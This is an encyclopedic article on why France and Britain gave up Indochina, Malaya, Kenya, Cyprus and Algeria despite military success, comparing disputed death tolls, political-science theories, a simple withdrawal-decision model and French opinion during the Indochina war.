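# Withdrawal despite military success in late colonial counterinsurgencies

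## The five wars and what counted as winning them

Between 1945 and 1962 France and Britain fought armed movements against their rule in five overseas territories: Indochina (now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia), Malaya (now peninsular Malaysia), Kenya, Cyprus and Algeria. All five wars ended with the colonial power giving up the territory. Only in Indochina had the insurgents beaten the colonial army in the field. In Malaya, Kenya and Algeria the army had the upper hand by the time the government left, and in Cyprus neither side had won. Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), an early academic study of the pattern, cited Algeria and the American war in Vietnam as evidence that a major power can lose to a small opponent despite overwhelming military superiority.

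Historians call the home country of an empire, including its government, voters, army and treasury, the metropole. France was the metropole for Algeria, and Britain was the metropole for Kenya. Settlers are people of European descent who live permanently in the colony and have their own political influence in the metropole. Algeria had by far the most settlers, with a little under a million in 1954 alongside about 8.4 million Muslims, according to *Paths to Victory* (2013), the American research organisation RAND's collection of detailed case studies of insurgencies since 1944.

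"Emergency" was the British legal term for rule by special powers, including detention without trial, during a colonial revolt. France also declared a state of emergency in Algeria in April 1955. According to Frédéric Médard's *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, French officials called the fighting there "law enforcement", and parliament did not call it a war until October 1999. A conscript is a citizen doing compulsory military service, rather than a professional, a foreign legionnaire or a colonial soldier. Britain used conscripts in all three of its wars, while France sent them to Algeria but not to Indochina.

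Counterinsurgency is a state's campaign against an armed movement that lives among the population and avoids open battle. The fighters get food, recruits and warnings from the people around them, so much of the work is not combat. Komer's *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect* (1972) describes a British strategy that combined civil, police, military and psychological measures and put its main effort into breaking the guerrillas' links to their popular base. The bluntest method was resettlement, the forced movement of rural people into guarded villages or camps. It displaced about 500,000 people in Malaya and over a million in Kenya by RAND's figures, and 2.3 million in Algeria by Médard's.

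### Engagements, suppression and territory

An army wins an engagement when it destroys the opposing force or drives it off. French troops did this repeatedly in the first years of the war in Indochina. The Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, learned that it would lose any evenly matched pitched battle and turned to ambushes. RAND writes that by 1947 the French believed they had the situation under control, while the Viet Minh held more than half the countryside.

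Suppressing the insurgency is harder. It means weakening the insurgents until they can neither hold ground nor threaten the state's control, which is what "military success" means from here on. Body counts are poor evidence of it, because a movement can replace its dead. The National Liberation Army (ALN), the armed wing of Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN), had about 46,000 fighters in 1958. Between February 1959 and March 1960, by Médard's figures, a French offensive killed 33,800 rebels and captured 14,100. These losses exceeded the ALN's entire 1958 strength, yet about 22,000 fighters remained. Either recruits kept arriving, or some of the dead were never fighters, or both. Weapons losses may be a better guide. Médard notes that in 1957 the ALN lost more weapons than it captured and imported combined, although some 2,000 a month were still entering the country.

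Keeping the territory is a political result, in which the colonial power remains sovereign. Withdrawal means giving up that sovereignty, even if the departing power keeps bases, treaties or influence. A government can withdraw even after its army has completely suppressed an insurgency.

RAND's scoring mixes these results. It counts Kenya as a win for the counterinsurgents and Algeria as a loss, although both countries became independent, less than a year and a half apart, and in both the army had badly weakened the insurgents inside the country. Much of the difference comes from when each case study ends. RAND ends the Kenyan case in 1956, when the army withdrew from operations, seven years before independence, but follows the Algerian war until independence in 1962. RAND seems aware of the problem, since it suggests that the Kenyan success was perhaps only temporary and describes the French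 defeat as political, "if not" military. If RAND had ended the Algerian case in the spring of 1960, it might well have looked like a win too.

### The wars compared

The force figures in the table cover different categories of people. RAND's total for Malaya in 1954 includes 40,000 regular troops and an armed local militia, the Home Guard, of 250,000. Médard's 460,000 for Algeria is the size of the French army there in August 1956. A later French commander raised the number of Muslims in the ranks to 210,000. For Cyprus, the National Army Museum in London gives 17,000 British servicemen by mid-1956, and other estimates of the eventual peak range from 25,000 to 40,000. The official Kenyan figures count insurgents killed, captured and surrendered over the whole war, not the movement's strength at any one time.

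*The Emergency 1948–1960 Malayan Communist Party strategies*, from Economic History of Malaya, gives a death toll of over 10,500 for Malaya, about one person in 500. RAND gives between 600 and 1,000 deaths for Cyprus. The Kenyan and Algerian tolls are seriously disputed.

| War | Peak forces: colonial power; insurgents | Deaths | Military position when the power decided to leave | Independence | What the power kept |
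|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indochina, 1946–54 | Several hundred thousand on each side by 1954, militias included | Several hundred thousand; no firm count | Defeat at Dien Bien Phu, with the Viet Minh strong across the north | Geneva settlement, July 1954 | No territory; some troops in the south until 1956 |
| Malaya, 1948–60 | 40,000 regulars, 61,000 police and special constables, 250,000 Home Guard; 7,000–8,000 guerrillas | Over 10,500, about 6,700 of them guerrillas | Guerrillas in small groups in deep jungle; very little combat after 1954 | 31 August 1957 | Troops and bases under a defence agreement; British-owned plantations and trading houses |
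| Kenya, 1952–60 | About 10,000 troops, plus police and Home Guard; about 17,000 insurgents killed, captured or surrendered over the whole war | Insurgent side: 11,503 officially; other estimates from 20,000 to 300,000 | Insurgency broken by late 1956 | 12 December 1963 | Military training and overflight rights by agreement |
| Cyprus, 1955–59 | 17,000 servicemen in mid-1956, later perhaps 25,000–40,000; about 300 guerrillas and 1,000 in an active underground | 600–1,000 | Guerrillas still active; British unable to secure the island | 16 August 1960 | Two sovereign base areas; a right to intervene as treaty guarantor |
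| Algeria, 1954–62 | 460,000 French troops in August 1956; about 46,000 ALN fighters in 1958 | About 300,000 on one academic estimate; 1.5 million officially in Algeria | ALN down to about 22,000 by March 1960, with most of its remaining men across the borders | 5 July 1962 | Lease on the naval base at Mers el-Kébir; temporary use of test sites in the Sahara |

Troop numbers do not predict the outcomes of these wars well. Counting soldiers alone, Britain had about five for every guerrilla in Malaya, and France had about ten in Algeria. Britain had more than fifty in Cyprus, yet that was the British campaign that came nowhere near finishing. EOKA, the Greek Cypriot movement, had 300 guerrillas, but many more people helped them. One Greek Cypriot calculation, which RAND treats with some caution, puts the number of people working for EOKA in one way or another at 25,000.

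Indochina is the exception in this comparison. France had made gains in the south, but it lost the set-piece battles it had long sought, most famously at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. It withdrew because it had lost, which makes Indochina a useful contrast with the wars in which the colonial power withdrew despite military success.

Cyprus is the hardest of the five to classify. British operations achieved little. A major sweep of the Troodos Mountains in June 1956 caught only a handful of EOKA members, according to the National Army Museum, and support for the guerrillas was so broad that the authorities could not even attempt resettlement. But EOKA did not defeat the garrison or win union with Greece, which was its aim. RAND scores the outcome as mixed, favouring the insurgents, and counts it as a loss for Britain, though "unfinished" seems more accurate.

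The army did succeed in the other three territories, though not equally. Kenya was probably the most complete success. Police captured the last major commander of the Mau Mau, the largely Kikuyu movement behind the revolt, in October 1956, and the army withdrew from operations within weeks. In Malaya the fighting had nearly stopped by the end of 1954, but some insurgents held out near the Thai border and the emergency stayed in force until July 1960.

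Military success was least complete in Algeria. According to a Tufts University case study of how the mass killing of civilians there ended, the FLN suffered from "extreme military weakness" and France had defeated it in almost every battle. But France had not destroyed its army, the ALN. By Médard's count, about 30,000 ALN soldiers were in Tunisia and Morocco, behind electrified border fences that they could not cross in strength, waiting to gain through diplomacy what they could not take by force. They posed little threat to French control of Algeria, but France could not reach them without attacking two sovereign states.

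### Why the death tolls for Algeria and Kenya differ

The French military dead are the least controversial part of the Algerian count. Mariani, a member of the French parliament, cites a defence ministry figure of 23,196 soldiers in a written question (*Question écrite n° 25056*, 1999). In its reply, the ministry described its data as an order of magnitude that further study might change. Médard gives 25,000, including 8,000 who died of accidents or illness.

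Estimates of Algerian deaths vary enormously. Since independence, the state's official number has been one and a half million "martyrs", which *The Algerian War, The Algerian Revolution* describes as central to the country's national identity. The same book reports that researchers comparing censuses from before and after the war estimated 350,000 to 400,000 deaths. Tufts puts deaths from all causes, including fighters, at around 300,000. It also gives a minimum of 87,788, but that figure excludes combatants from both armies. It is the sum of 55,000 civilians, 30,000 Algerians who had served France, and 2,788 European civilians. The 55,000 is the low end of a range that the historian Gilbert Meynier drew from French army documents.

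Adding them back closes most of the gap. Médard puts the ALN's dead at 153,000, including 10,000 killed in its internal purges. With the French soldiers and the groups in the Tufts minimum, the total is about 270,000, assuming the categories do not overlap much. The census method gives a higher result, plausibly because it also counts deaths that no army recorded, but its accuracy depends on the two censuses. All of these counts are far below 1.5 million.

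The number of harkis killed is also disputed. The word now covers Algerians who served in the French army as soldiers or auxiliaries, many of whom other Algerians killed as traitors around the time of independence. Community activists have put the dead as high as 150,000. The historian Benjamin Stora estimates 15,000 to 30,000, and the historian Eldridge 60,000 to 75,000. Most of the killing took place in the summer of 1962, when French rule had ended and the new state was barely functioning, so a reliable register was never likely. The estimates also cover different groups of people. Médard's figure of about 70,000, for example, includes members of the men's families.

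The dispute over Kenya's death toll is almost entirely about the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group, from which Mau Mau drew most of its support. The other losses are roughly agreed: 32 settlers, about 200 soldiers and police, and around 1,800 to 2,000 African civilians. The official count of Mau Mau killed in action was 11,503. According to the London Review of Books' *Histories of the Hanged*, a review of histories of the war by David Anderson and Caroline Elkins, Anderson thinks the real number was probably above 20,000. Elkins claims that up to 100,000 more people died in detention camps.

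Elkins also gives a larger figure, inferred from census data. Africa Review of Books' *Imperial Reckoning, The Untold Story of Britain’s Gulag in Kenya* quotes her as finding between 130,000 and 300,000 Kikuyu "unaccounted for". She compared the Kikuyu population in the 1962 census with the size it would have reached had it grown as fast as comparable African groups. Besides deaths, the shortfall includes children whom couples never had because the men were in camps, errors in the 1948 or 1962 census, and any ordinary difference in growth between peoples. A letter in The New York Review of Books complained that she offered minimal evidence beyond those two censuses, and openDemocracy's *Daniel Goldhagen and Kenya recycling fantasy*, a hostile piece, calls the 300,000 figure completely unreliable.

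The demographer Blacker made the more useful criticism in *The demography of Mau Mau* (2007). He argued that birth and death rates differed among Kenya's peoples for reasons such as malaria, education and age at marriage, so comparing one group with others cannot isolate the deaths caused by the emergency. He instead used what Kikuyu women had told census-takers about how many of their children were living and how many had died, drawing on incomplete data from 1948 and fuller answers from 1969, and modelled deaths at other ages from these. He estimated 30,000 to 60,000 excess deaths, and admitted that the margins of error were large. This does not contradict Anderson, who was estimating people killed in combat, because Blacker's range covers all deaths above the normal rate, including any from starvation or illness in the camps and guarded villages.

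## Why a stronger side gives up: cost, stake and the terms of leaving

Military defeat explains why France left Indochina, but not why it left Algeria or why Britain left Malaya and Kenya. Political scientists have looked for the cause in the colonial power's domestic politics and in how its army fought. Both explanations fit Algeria better than the British successes in Malaya and Kenya, mostly because they are about why a government stops fighting. Giving up a territory after the fighting is over is a different decision, which depends on the value of keeping the territory and on what the government can get by leaving.

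### How a limited war divides the stronger side

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* begins with the fact that the insurgents cannot invade the metropole. The FLN could never have occupied Paris, while French troops were already in Algiers. Mack therefore calls the war "total" for the insurgents, who are fighting for survival, and "limited" for the great power, whose existence is not at risk. The great power's government cannot mobilise everything it has, and at the start nobody thinks it needs to, because the gap in strength makes victory look certain. Even in 1968, at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, the United States had only about 0.25 per cent of its population there.

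A war for survival takes priority over everything else, but a limited war has to compete for money, men and attention with the other aims that ministries, parties and interest groups pursue. Hardly anyone objects if it ends quickly, but if it drags on, the government may have to raise taxes, extend conscription or put up with inflation, and the people who lose by this see no good reason for it. Mack argues that the guerrillas win by steadily adding to these burdens. Dead soldiers and destroyed equipment matter strategically only when they lead to quarrels at home. The quarrels then add to the burden, since they use up time and goodwill that the government wanted for something else.

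Mack explains moral objections in the same way. The firebombing of Dresden caused no great outrage in wartime Britain, whereas napalm and defoliants in Vietnam met with widespread protest. He thinks people question the methods of a war more readily when their own survival does not depend on it, and does not think the British were more callous than the Americans.

The army meanwhile faces a dilemma that Mack takes from Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese general Giap. To control territory it must spread out, which leaves small posts open to attack, but if it concentrates its men it leaves other districts unguarded. More troops would help but would also increase opposition at home, and bringing troops home to calm the critics makes the military problem worse. On this account, political leaders finally give in because they have run out of support for the war, not because they have changed their minds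 about it.

Algeria fits this argument well. France kept adding troops, and the larger the force became, the more the war affected life in France. Mack thinks these effects at home did more to turn the French against the war than the suffering of Algerians did. He reads Indochina similarly. Only 3 per cent of the French forces there fought at Dien Bien Phu, and the United States was paying for most of the war, so he thinks France still had the resources to continue but lost the political ability to send more men. That is a fair point about French resources, but the Viet Minh still had to win a major battle to get this result.

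Malaya and Kenya are harder for Mack's theory to explain. His list of wars in which nationalists gained their objectives includes Indochina, Algeria and Cyprus, but not Malaya or Kenya. The omission makes sense, because in his theory political support for a war erodes only if the insurgents can keep imposing costs. Mau Mau could no longer do so after 1956, yet Britain gave up Kenya seven years later.

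Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, narrows the argument to democracies and sets out three conditions under which they fail. The state must depend on society for its soldiers, the educated public must differ from the state in its values about how much sacrifice and brutality the war can justify, and that public must have enough political weight to affect policy. Such a government has trouble finding a level of violence its citizens will accept, because holding back means more of its soldiers die and their families object, while saving soldiers through more brutal methods brings moral objections. Opposition from a minority can be enough to decide the matter. Merom's main cases are France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon.

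The first condition helps to distinguish the two French wars, since only the war in Algeria depended on conscripts. In Indochina, France fought on for eight years until it lost a battle. The British wars fit the theory less well, because Britain also used conscripts and its public had considerable political influence. British losses may plausibly have been too small to expose the conflict over values, but then the theory does not explain why Britain left.

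Mack and Merom also disagree about Algeria. Mack treats the costs to the French as the main factor and the brutality as a lesser one, while Merom treats objections to brutality as half of the problem. France suffered casualties and learned about the torture during the same years, so it is hard to tell which did more to drive opposition to the war.

### A model of the decision to leave

A small model helps to separate the cost of fighting from the value of what the government is fighting for. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and none of the authors discussed here proposed it. Suppose that a government is fighting to keep a colony and can leave at any time. Six quantities describe its position:

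- **b** is the yearly benefit of holding the colony, including trade, bases, prestige and the support of settlers at home.
- **g** is the holding cost, meaning the yearly cost of garrisoning and governing the place once the fighting is won.
- **c** is the yearly cost of fighting, including political trouble in the metropole, minus whatever the colony still brings in during the war.
- **h** is the yearly chance of final victory.
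- **r** is the discount rate, at which the government marks down future gains compared with present ones.
- **L** is the exit offer, or what the government can keep or gain by leaving on agreed terms.

The stake, V, is what the colony is worth after victory. A yearly surplus of b − g that lasts indefinitely has a present value of

V = (b − g)/r.

Let W be the value of continuing the war. If the government treats W as an asset, the yearly return on it, rW, must equal the expected gain from winning minus the cost of fighting: rW = h(V − W) − c. Solving for W gives

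W = (hV − c)/(r + h).

The government leaves when L is greater than W.

In every row of the table, b is 8, r is 0.05 and L is 30. The first row shows the starting position, where the stake is 100, continuing is worth 40, and the government stays.

| Situation | h | c | g | V | W | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 100 | 40 | Stays |
| The army does better | 0.3 | 8 | 3 | 100 | 63 | Stays |
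| Holding cost rises | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 40 | −8 | Leaves |
| The army does better and holding cost rises | 0.3 | 8 | 6 | 40 | 11 | Leaves |

The last row shows the pattern that needs explaining. The army has cut the expected length of the war from five years to a little over three and is spending less each year, yet the government now prefers to leave. It leaves because the yearly surplus it expects after victory has fallen from 5 to 2. Military success did not cause this, since taken alone it raised the value of continuing from 40 to 63.

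In this model, a higher chance of victory always makes continuing more attractive, as long as the colony has some value and fighting has some cost. But W can never rise above V. If the exit offer is worth more than the colony, the government will leave however well its army performs, even if fighting costs nothing.

Once a government has won the fighting, it only has to compare V with L. With the numbers in the last row, it would compare 40 with 30 and stay, unless the holding cost rose above 6.5. A government still fighting the same war would leave at any holding cost above about 4.9. Between these two figures, a quick victory would keep the colony. Above 6.5, the government would leave even after winning. Kenya, where Britain left years after winning, would have to belong in this higher range. Algeria could belong in either, because the FLN still had an army across the border when France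 negotiated.

The cost of holding a colony can rise while the army is winning, sometimes because of the methods it uses to win. Villagers the army has resettled need food, policing and eventually land. A government that has promised reforms to win people over has to pay for those reforms, and it may need to keep a large garrison for years in case the revolt starts again.

Exit offers also differ between powers. Mack observes that France and Britain shed the cost of administering their African colonies when they left, but kept the benefits of their investments and special trade relations. In the model this is a high L. Portugal could not expect the same. Its economy was comparatively underdeveloped and non-Portuguese capital increasingly dominated the main businesses in its African territories, so it would have lost its benefits along with political control. Mack gives this as one reason the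 weakest colonial power held on longest. Some younger Portuguese technocrats saw a different exit offer in closer association with the European Community, which required an end to the African wars.

Other governments can also change what a war costs. The United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands unless it settled with the Indonesian nationalists, which made each further year of that war more expensive for the Dutch. Mack thought it was impossible to generalize about such pressure because it depends on the period and the alliances involved. He saw little foreign pressure on Britain over Kenya.

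The model treats the government as a single actor, but settlers, generals, ministers and taxpayers each have a different V. According to Mack, the colony is a matter of survival for settlers, who impede withdrawal. The model also treats L as fixed, but a weakened insurgency may accept terms that it would have refused earlier, so military success can improve the terms of leaving and bring withdrawal forward. Delay can make the terms worse. French concessions in Algeria repeatedly came too late, after the nationalists had raised their demands. Leaving one colony may also encourage revolts in others, which would lower L.

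A more serious weakness is that the model can fit almost any withdrawal in hindsight. Someone who already knows that France left Algeria can always assume that V had fallen. The explanation is useful only if evidence from before the decision shows that ministers expected high holding costs or saw a good offer.

### Strategy, information and the five wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, accepts that great powers are politically vulnerable in small wars but doubts that relative strength explains how much they care. The United States came to treat South Vietnam as a test of its credibility, and Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that the route to India, and so the empire, depended on the Cape. He also points out that Mack cannot explain why some unequal wars end quickly and others drag on, or why the stronger side loses more often now than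 it used to, when the gap in power is equally large in all these cases.

He argues instead that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match. The strong side can attack the enemy's forces directly, or it can use what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war to reach a military or political goal. The weak side can defend itself with conventional forces or fight as guerrillas. If both sides target the opponent's forces, the stronger one wins quickly. Barbarism can also defeat guerrillas, because it destroys the civilian support they depend on. Strength matters less when the strategies differ, as when a conventional army chases guerrillas who avoid battle, or when bombers attack the civilians of a country that is defending itself conventionally. Such wars last longer than the public expected, which gives opposition at home time to grow.

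Arreguín-Toft tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War project. For each side he multiplied population by the size of the armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The strong side won 76 per cent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched and 37 per cent of those in which they differed. Wars with matching approaches lasted an average of 2.69 years, and the others 4.86 years. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which makes some sense for a great power but lowers its win rate.

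Differences in strategy explain the historical trend less well than Arreguín-Toft suggests. His 2005 book reports that strong sides won 88.2 per cent of unequal wars between 1800 and 1849 but only 48.8 per cent between 1950 and 1999, a fall of 39 percentage points. According to his 2001 article, the share of wars in which the two sides used different strategic approaches rose from 5.9 to 22.2 per cent over roughly the same period. If the strong side's success rate in each type of war had stayed at its average, that change would have lowered its overall success rate by only about six points. The book and the article count slightly different sets of wars, but the difference is too small to close the gap. Something else must also have made the same kinds of war harder to win, or made governments less willing to keep what they had won.

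Arreguín-Toft's definitions fit the fighting in the five wars fairly well. He classes the forced relocation of villagers in South Vietnam as a mild form of barbarism. By that standard the resettlement campaigns in Malaya, Kenya and Algeria would count too, and his theory would correctly predict that the army gained the upper hand in all three. Cyprus, where conventional sweeps failed to catch guerrillas, also fits. Dien Bien Phu does not, because under his theory a set-piece battle should have favoured France.

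He is less helpful on why the winners left. On Algeria, he argues that torture helped France win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but that once the public knew of it, opposition grew in France and resistance revived in Algeria. He concludes that barbarism can win a war but always backfires if the aim is long-term political control. He says much less about Malaya and Cyprus, which appear in a footnote among eight conflicts whose outcome was affected by conciliation, a category that includes amnesties, power sharing and political reform. Cyprus is an odd inclusion, because the whole conflict killed no more than 1,000 people, his threshold for battle deaths in a single year. His four strategies are ways of winning a war, and he deliberately leaves out ways of ending one. That is reasonable for a study of victory, but it puts two of the five colonial withdrawals largely outside the theory.

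Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, blame the way modern armies move and supply themselves. A nineteenth-century army that lived off the land dealt with villagers constantly and learned a lot from them. A mechanised army carries its own fuel and rations, so it has little contact with villagers and has trouble telling insurgents from bystanders. As a result, it punishes and rewards the wrong people, which can drive more people into the insurgency.

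They tested this on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, and also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. States with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and states whose opponents had outside support. Rough terrain made no clear difference, and the evidence on relative power and type of government was mixed. These are statistical associations, and a state that buys more vehicles differs from others in many ways, which is presumably the reason for the comparison within one army.

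Outside support matches the outcomes of the five wars better than mechanisation does. The Viet Minh had help from China, EOKA from Greece, and the FLN from Tunisia and Morocco. The Malayan communists and Mau Mau had very little, and Britain suppressed those two insurgencies most thoroughly. Information clearly mattered too, but mechanisation was not always why troops lacked it. British troops in Cyprus learned little because most Greek Cypriots supported EOKA, and they would probably have learned little on foot too. In Malaya, the Home Guard gave the government armed supporters in the villages.

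Lyall and Wilson judge a war by whether the state defeats the insurgents or at least avoids meeting their demands. This measure is closer to the political result than a count of battles would be. Malaya is still difficult to score, because the communists wanted both an end to British rule and a communist state, and Britain gave up the territory but handed it to the communists' opponents.

### How an expected exit changes loyalists' choices

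Loyalists are colonised people who fight or work for the colonial state. They supply much of what raises h in the model: information, local police, and guards who know who belongs in a village. They also have the most to lose if the state leaves. A soldier from the metropole can go home, but a village headman who has named guerrillas to the police usually cannot leave.

A local man deciding whether to serve the colonial power has to consider the chance that it will leave. Let p be that chance, B what he gains by serving if it stays, and D what he loses for having served if it goes. Serving is better than staying neutral only if (1 − p)B is greater than pD, which means that p must be below B/(B + D). If the loss is nine times the gain, a chance of withdrawal above 10 per cent is enough to deter him. He can hedge without changing sides by reporting less, paying the insurgents a little, or sending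 one son to each side.

Hedging by loyalists makes withdrawal more likely. In the model's starting position, the government stays because continuing is worth 40 and the exit offer is worth 30. If loyalists pass on less information because they expect it to leave, the yearly chance of victory might fall from 0.2 to 0.15. Continuing is then worth only 25, so the government leaves. A false rumour of withdrawal could have the same effect as a true one if enough people believed it.

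Governments therefore have a strong reason to deny that they will ever leave. Mack recounts that a few days after the Algerian revolt began, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, rejected talks with the rebels, saying "the only negotiation is war". Seven and a half years later, France had granted all the rebels' initial demands. Such denials reassure people less each time, because a government secretly planning to leave would say the same thing. Loyalists probably learn more from whether the government brings troops home, opens talks or stops investing in the colony. So troop withdrawals that calm opponents of the war in the metropole also warn its supporters in the colony that the government may leave.

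Settlers react differently, because they can rarely make peace with the insurgents. Mack describes them as intensely loyal to the metropole until they believe it has deserted them, when they may try to keep power on their own. The Algerian settlers tried this and failed, while the white Rhodesians declared independence from Britain and succeeded. A government that expects a settler revolt has to treat the burden of suppressing it as a drawback of its exit offer.

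For loyalists, much depends on D. A government can lower it with a credible amnesty or by evacuating those at risk, though the killing of harkis in 1962 showed that a promise of safety meant little after the French army had stopped protecting them. D can become negative if the loyalists expect to take over the state. An announced withdrawal then gives them a reason to fight harder, because the insurgents are their rivals for power after independence.

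## Indochina: a war fought without conscripts and lost in the field

Indochina was the only one of the five wars that the colonial army lost. French governments sent no conscripts there, and Thomas points out in *The Geneva Conference of 1954* that the settlers were too few to form a political constituency. Governments therefore escaped two pressures that they later faced over Algeria, and were fairly free to continue an unpopular war, which they did for nearly eight years.

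### Who fought and who paid

The Expeditionary Corps, France's army in Indochina, grew from about 53,000 men in January 1946 to 204,000 in January 1954, not counting local auxiliaries. *Expeditionary Corps*, an entry in the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) historical dictionary of the war, describes it as an army of professionals and volunteers. According to the military historian Michel Bodin, whom the entry cites, almost two thirds of the men were not French nationals. They came above all from Indochina itself, but also from North Africa, Senegal and other African colonies, and the Foreign Legion, which included many Germans. From 1948 the army made up for its shortage of Europeans by creating mixed units, even in the Legion and the paratroops. The French-backed State of Vietnam also had its own army, which numbered 310,000 by July 1954. The war killed 92,797 soldiers on the French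 side, according to Thomas.

When the Americans asked for more men, French governments usually replied that they needed their troops in Europe. *Aid for France in Indochina, 1950-54*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, records this as their standing reason for not sending draftees. The reason was a fair one, since France had obligations to NATO and worried about German rearmament. But domestic politics mattered too. The Gaullist party, the RPF, argued harder than any other major party for a bigger military effort, and according to Thomas even its fervent supporters did not go as far as proposing to send conscripts.

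The war still weakened the army at home. The U.S. State Department's August 1953 report, *Further United States Support For France And The Associated States Of Indochina*, noted that the war had absorbed a large share of the regular army's officers and non-commissioned officers. It also attributed budget deficits and inflation in France to the war and rearmament.

The United States paid a growing share of the war's costs, though less than people often claim. The US Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Increases Its Commitment to Aiding the French Military* puts the US share at "as much as 80 percent" of France's war costs. The historian Hugues Tertrais, whose figures appear in UQAM's *Financial Cost of Indochina War, France*, estimated the total from 1945 to 1955 at about 3,000 billion francs and found that France had paid around 70 per cent of it. The 80 per cent figure matches what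 Paris requested in August 1953 for 1954 alone. The State Department calculated that under the French programme Washington would have covered about half of that year's budget spending, or 61 per cent including equipment. Mack's statement that the United States was paying for most of the war is therefore plausible for the final year but wrong for the war as a whole.

Thomas argues that American money strengthened the impression in France that the war was not really a French concern, which made it easier to criticise and easier to ignore. In the model of the previous section, the aid lowered c, the cost of fighting, but may also have lowered V, the stake.

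### Public opinion from 1947 to 1954

*1945-1954 : La Guerre d’Indochine* (2014) collects the results of several polls in which the polling institute Ifop asked the French what should be done in Indochina. In the early polls, at least, people answered in their own words. Ifop then sorted the answers into categories that varied from poll to poll, so small changes between polls mean little. The table gives percentages and omits minor answers.

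| Date | Restore order or send reinforcements | Negotiate, or stop the war and recognise independence | Withdraw the troops | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1947 | 37 | 37 | – | 21 |
| July 1949 | 19 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| October 1950 | 27 | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| May 1953 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 23 |
| February 1954 | 7 | 42 | 18 | 29 |

French opinion on the war was evenly divided in 1947. In a July 1949 poll, 49 per cent wanted to end the war or pull out, and 19 per cent wanted to fight on. Ifop connects this change with the communist victory in China and increased Chinese aid to the Viet Minh. But Mao's armies reached the Indochinese border in November 1949, according to the Pentagon Papers, and UQAM dates the effect of Chinese aid from 1950, both after the poll. More probably, people had tired of a war that had gone on for two and a half years without a result.

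Chinese aid transformed the fighting that followed. In October 1950 the French abandoned Cao Bang, a post near the Chinese border, and the Viet Minh destroyed both the retreating garrison and the column sent to meet it. French military spending in Indochina rose by 47 per cent between 1950 and 1951. Yet support for restoring order was higher in Ifop's October 1950 poll than in 1949. The Korean War had begun that June, and 44 per cent of respondents now saw Indochina as part of a general struggle between capitalism and communism, while only 9 per cent called it a purely French affair. Seeing the war as part of a wider struggle may have made it seem more worth fighting, even after a serious defeat.

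A new commander, General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, won several battles in early 1951. In April, 32 per cent of respondents wanted to send reinforcements, 26 per cent wanted to withdraw the troops and 37 per cent gave no opinion. Ifop interprets this as a recovery in morale, and it probably was one, but the institute had changed the question. None of the answers it reported mentioned negotiation, which had been a popular choice six months earlier.

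The recovery did not last. By February 1954 only 7 per cent wanted to restore order or send reinforcements, while 60 per cent wanted to negotiate or withdraw. Support for restoring order had already fallen among RPF sympathisers, from 52 per cent in October 1950 to 36 per cent in May 1953. The February 1954 poll came a month before the Viet Minh attacked Dien Bien Phu, so that battle cannot have caused the collapse in support.

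But most people were not paying close attention. In February 1954 only 23 per cent said they followed news of the war regularly in the papers, down from 30 per cent the previous May. The share who never followed it had risen from 22 to 32 per cent.

### Dien Bien Phu

In May 1953 the government of René Mayer gave General Henri Navarre command in Indochina. According to UQAM, his task was to strengthen the French position enough to negotiate, without increasing the cost. Joseph Laniel, who succeeded Mayer as prime minister at the end of June, told the Americans he intended to win, but he was asking them for $400 million at the time. By late 1953, Thomas writes, senior French planners agreed with the war's harshest critics that peace talks made sense. Socialist deputies asked why France should keep fighting for terms it could probably get by negotiating immediately.

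Navarre placed a garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in the north-west near Laos, and the Viet Minh surrounded it. The VVA Veteran, an American veterans' magazine, puts the garrison at 15,000 men and the besieging army at 50,000, with artillery supplied by China. France pleaded for American bombers, but they never came. The camp fell on 7 May 1954, after 57 days of fighting by Ifop's count. The Geneva conference, which had opened in April, began discussing Indochina the next day.

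Mack's point that only 3 per cent of the French forces fought in the battle is about right if the total includes the new Vietnamese national army. But the garrison was closer to 6 per cent of the 251,000 French Union troops in Indochina that July, and it included some of France's best battalions.

### Mendès France's deadline and the threat to send conscripts

On 12 June the National Assembly brought down Laniel by 306 votes to 296. The American embassy interpreted the vote as a sign that deputies wanted France to lower its terms for peace (U.S. State Department, *Editorial Note*). Laniel's successor, Pierre Mendès France, had long opposed the war. On 17 June he offered the deputies a "contract" under which he would bring back a negotiated agreement within four weeks or resign (Romo-Navarrete 2008, *Changer pour conserver*). The deadline became 20 July. Diplomats disagreed about whether this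 was wise, since it put him under time pressure that his opponents did not share.

He also threatened to send conscripts, but probably not in that speech. Far Outliers' *U.S. & France Shift Vietnam Policy* (2025), an extract from Fredrik Logevall's history *Embers of War*, places the threat in his June appeal for the Assembly's support. *Attitude of France* (1954), a report from Paris in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, dates it to 7 July. July is the safer date because the newspaper printed its report just two days later.

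The threat was also more limited than later summaries suggest. Mendès France said that if the talks failed, his last act before resigning would be to submit a bill authorising the dispatch of conscripts. He wanted parliament's approval beforehand because his resignation might lead to a long ministerial crisis. About two months earlier, under Laniel, the army had already called up some 80,000 men early in case it needed to send conscripts.

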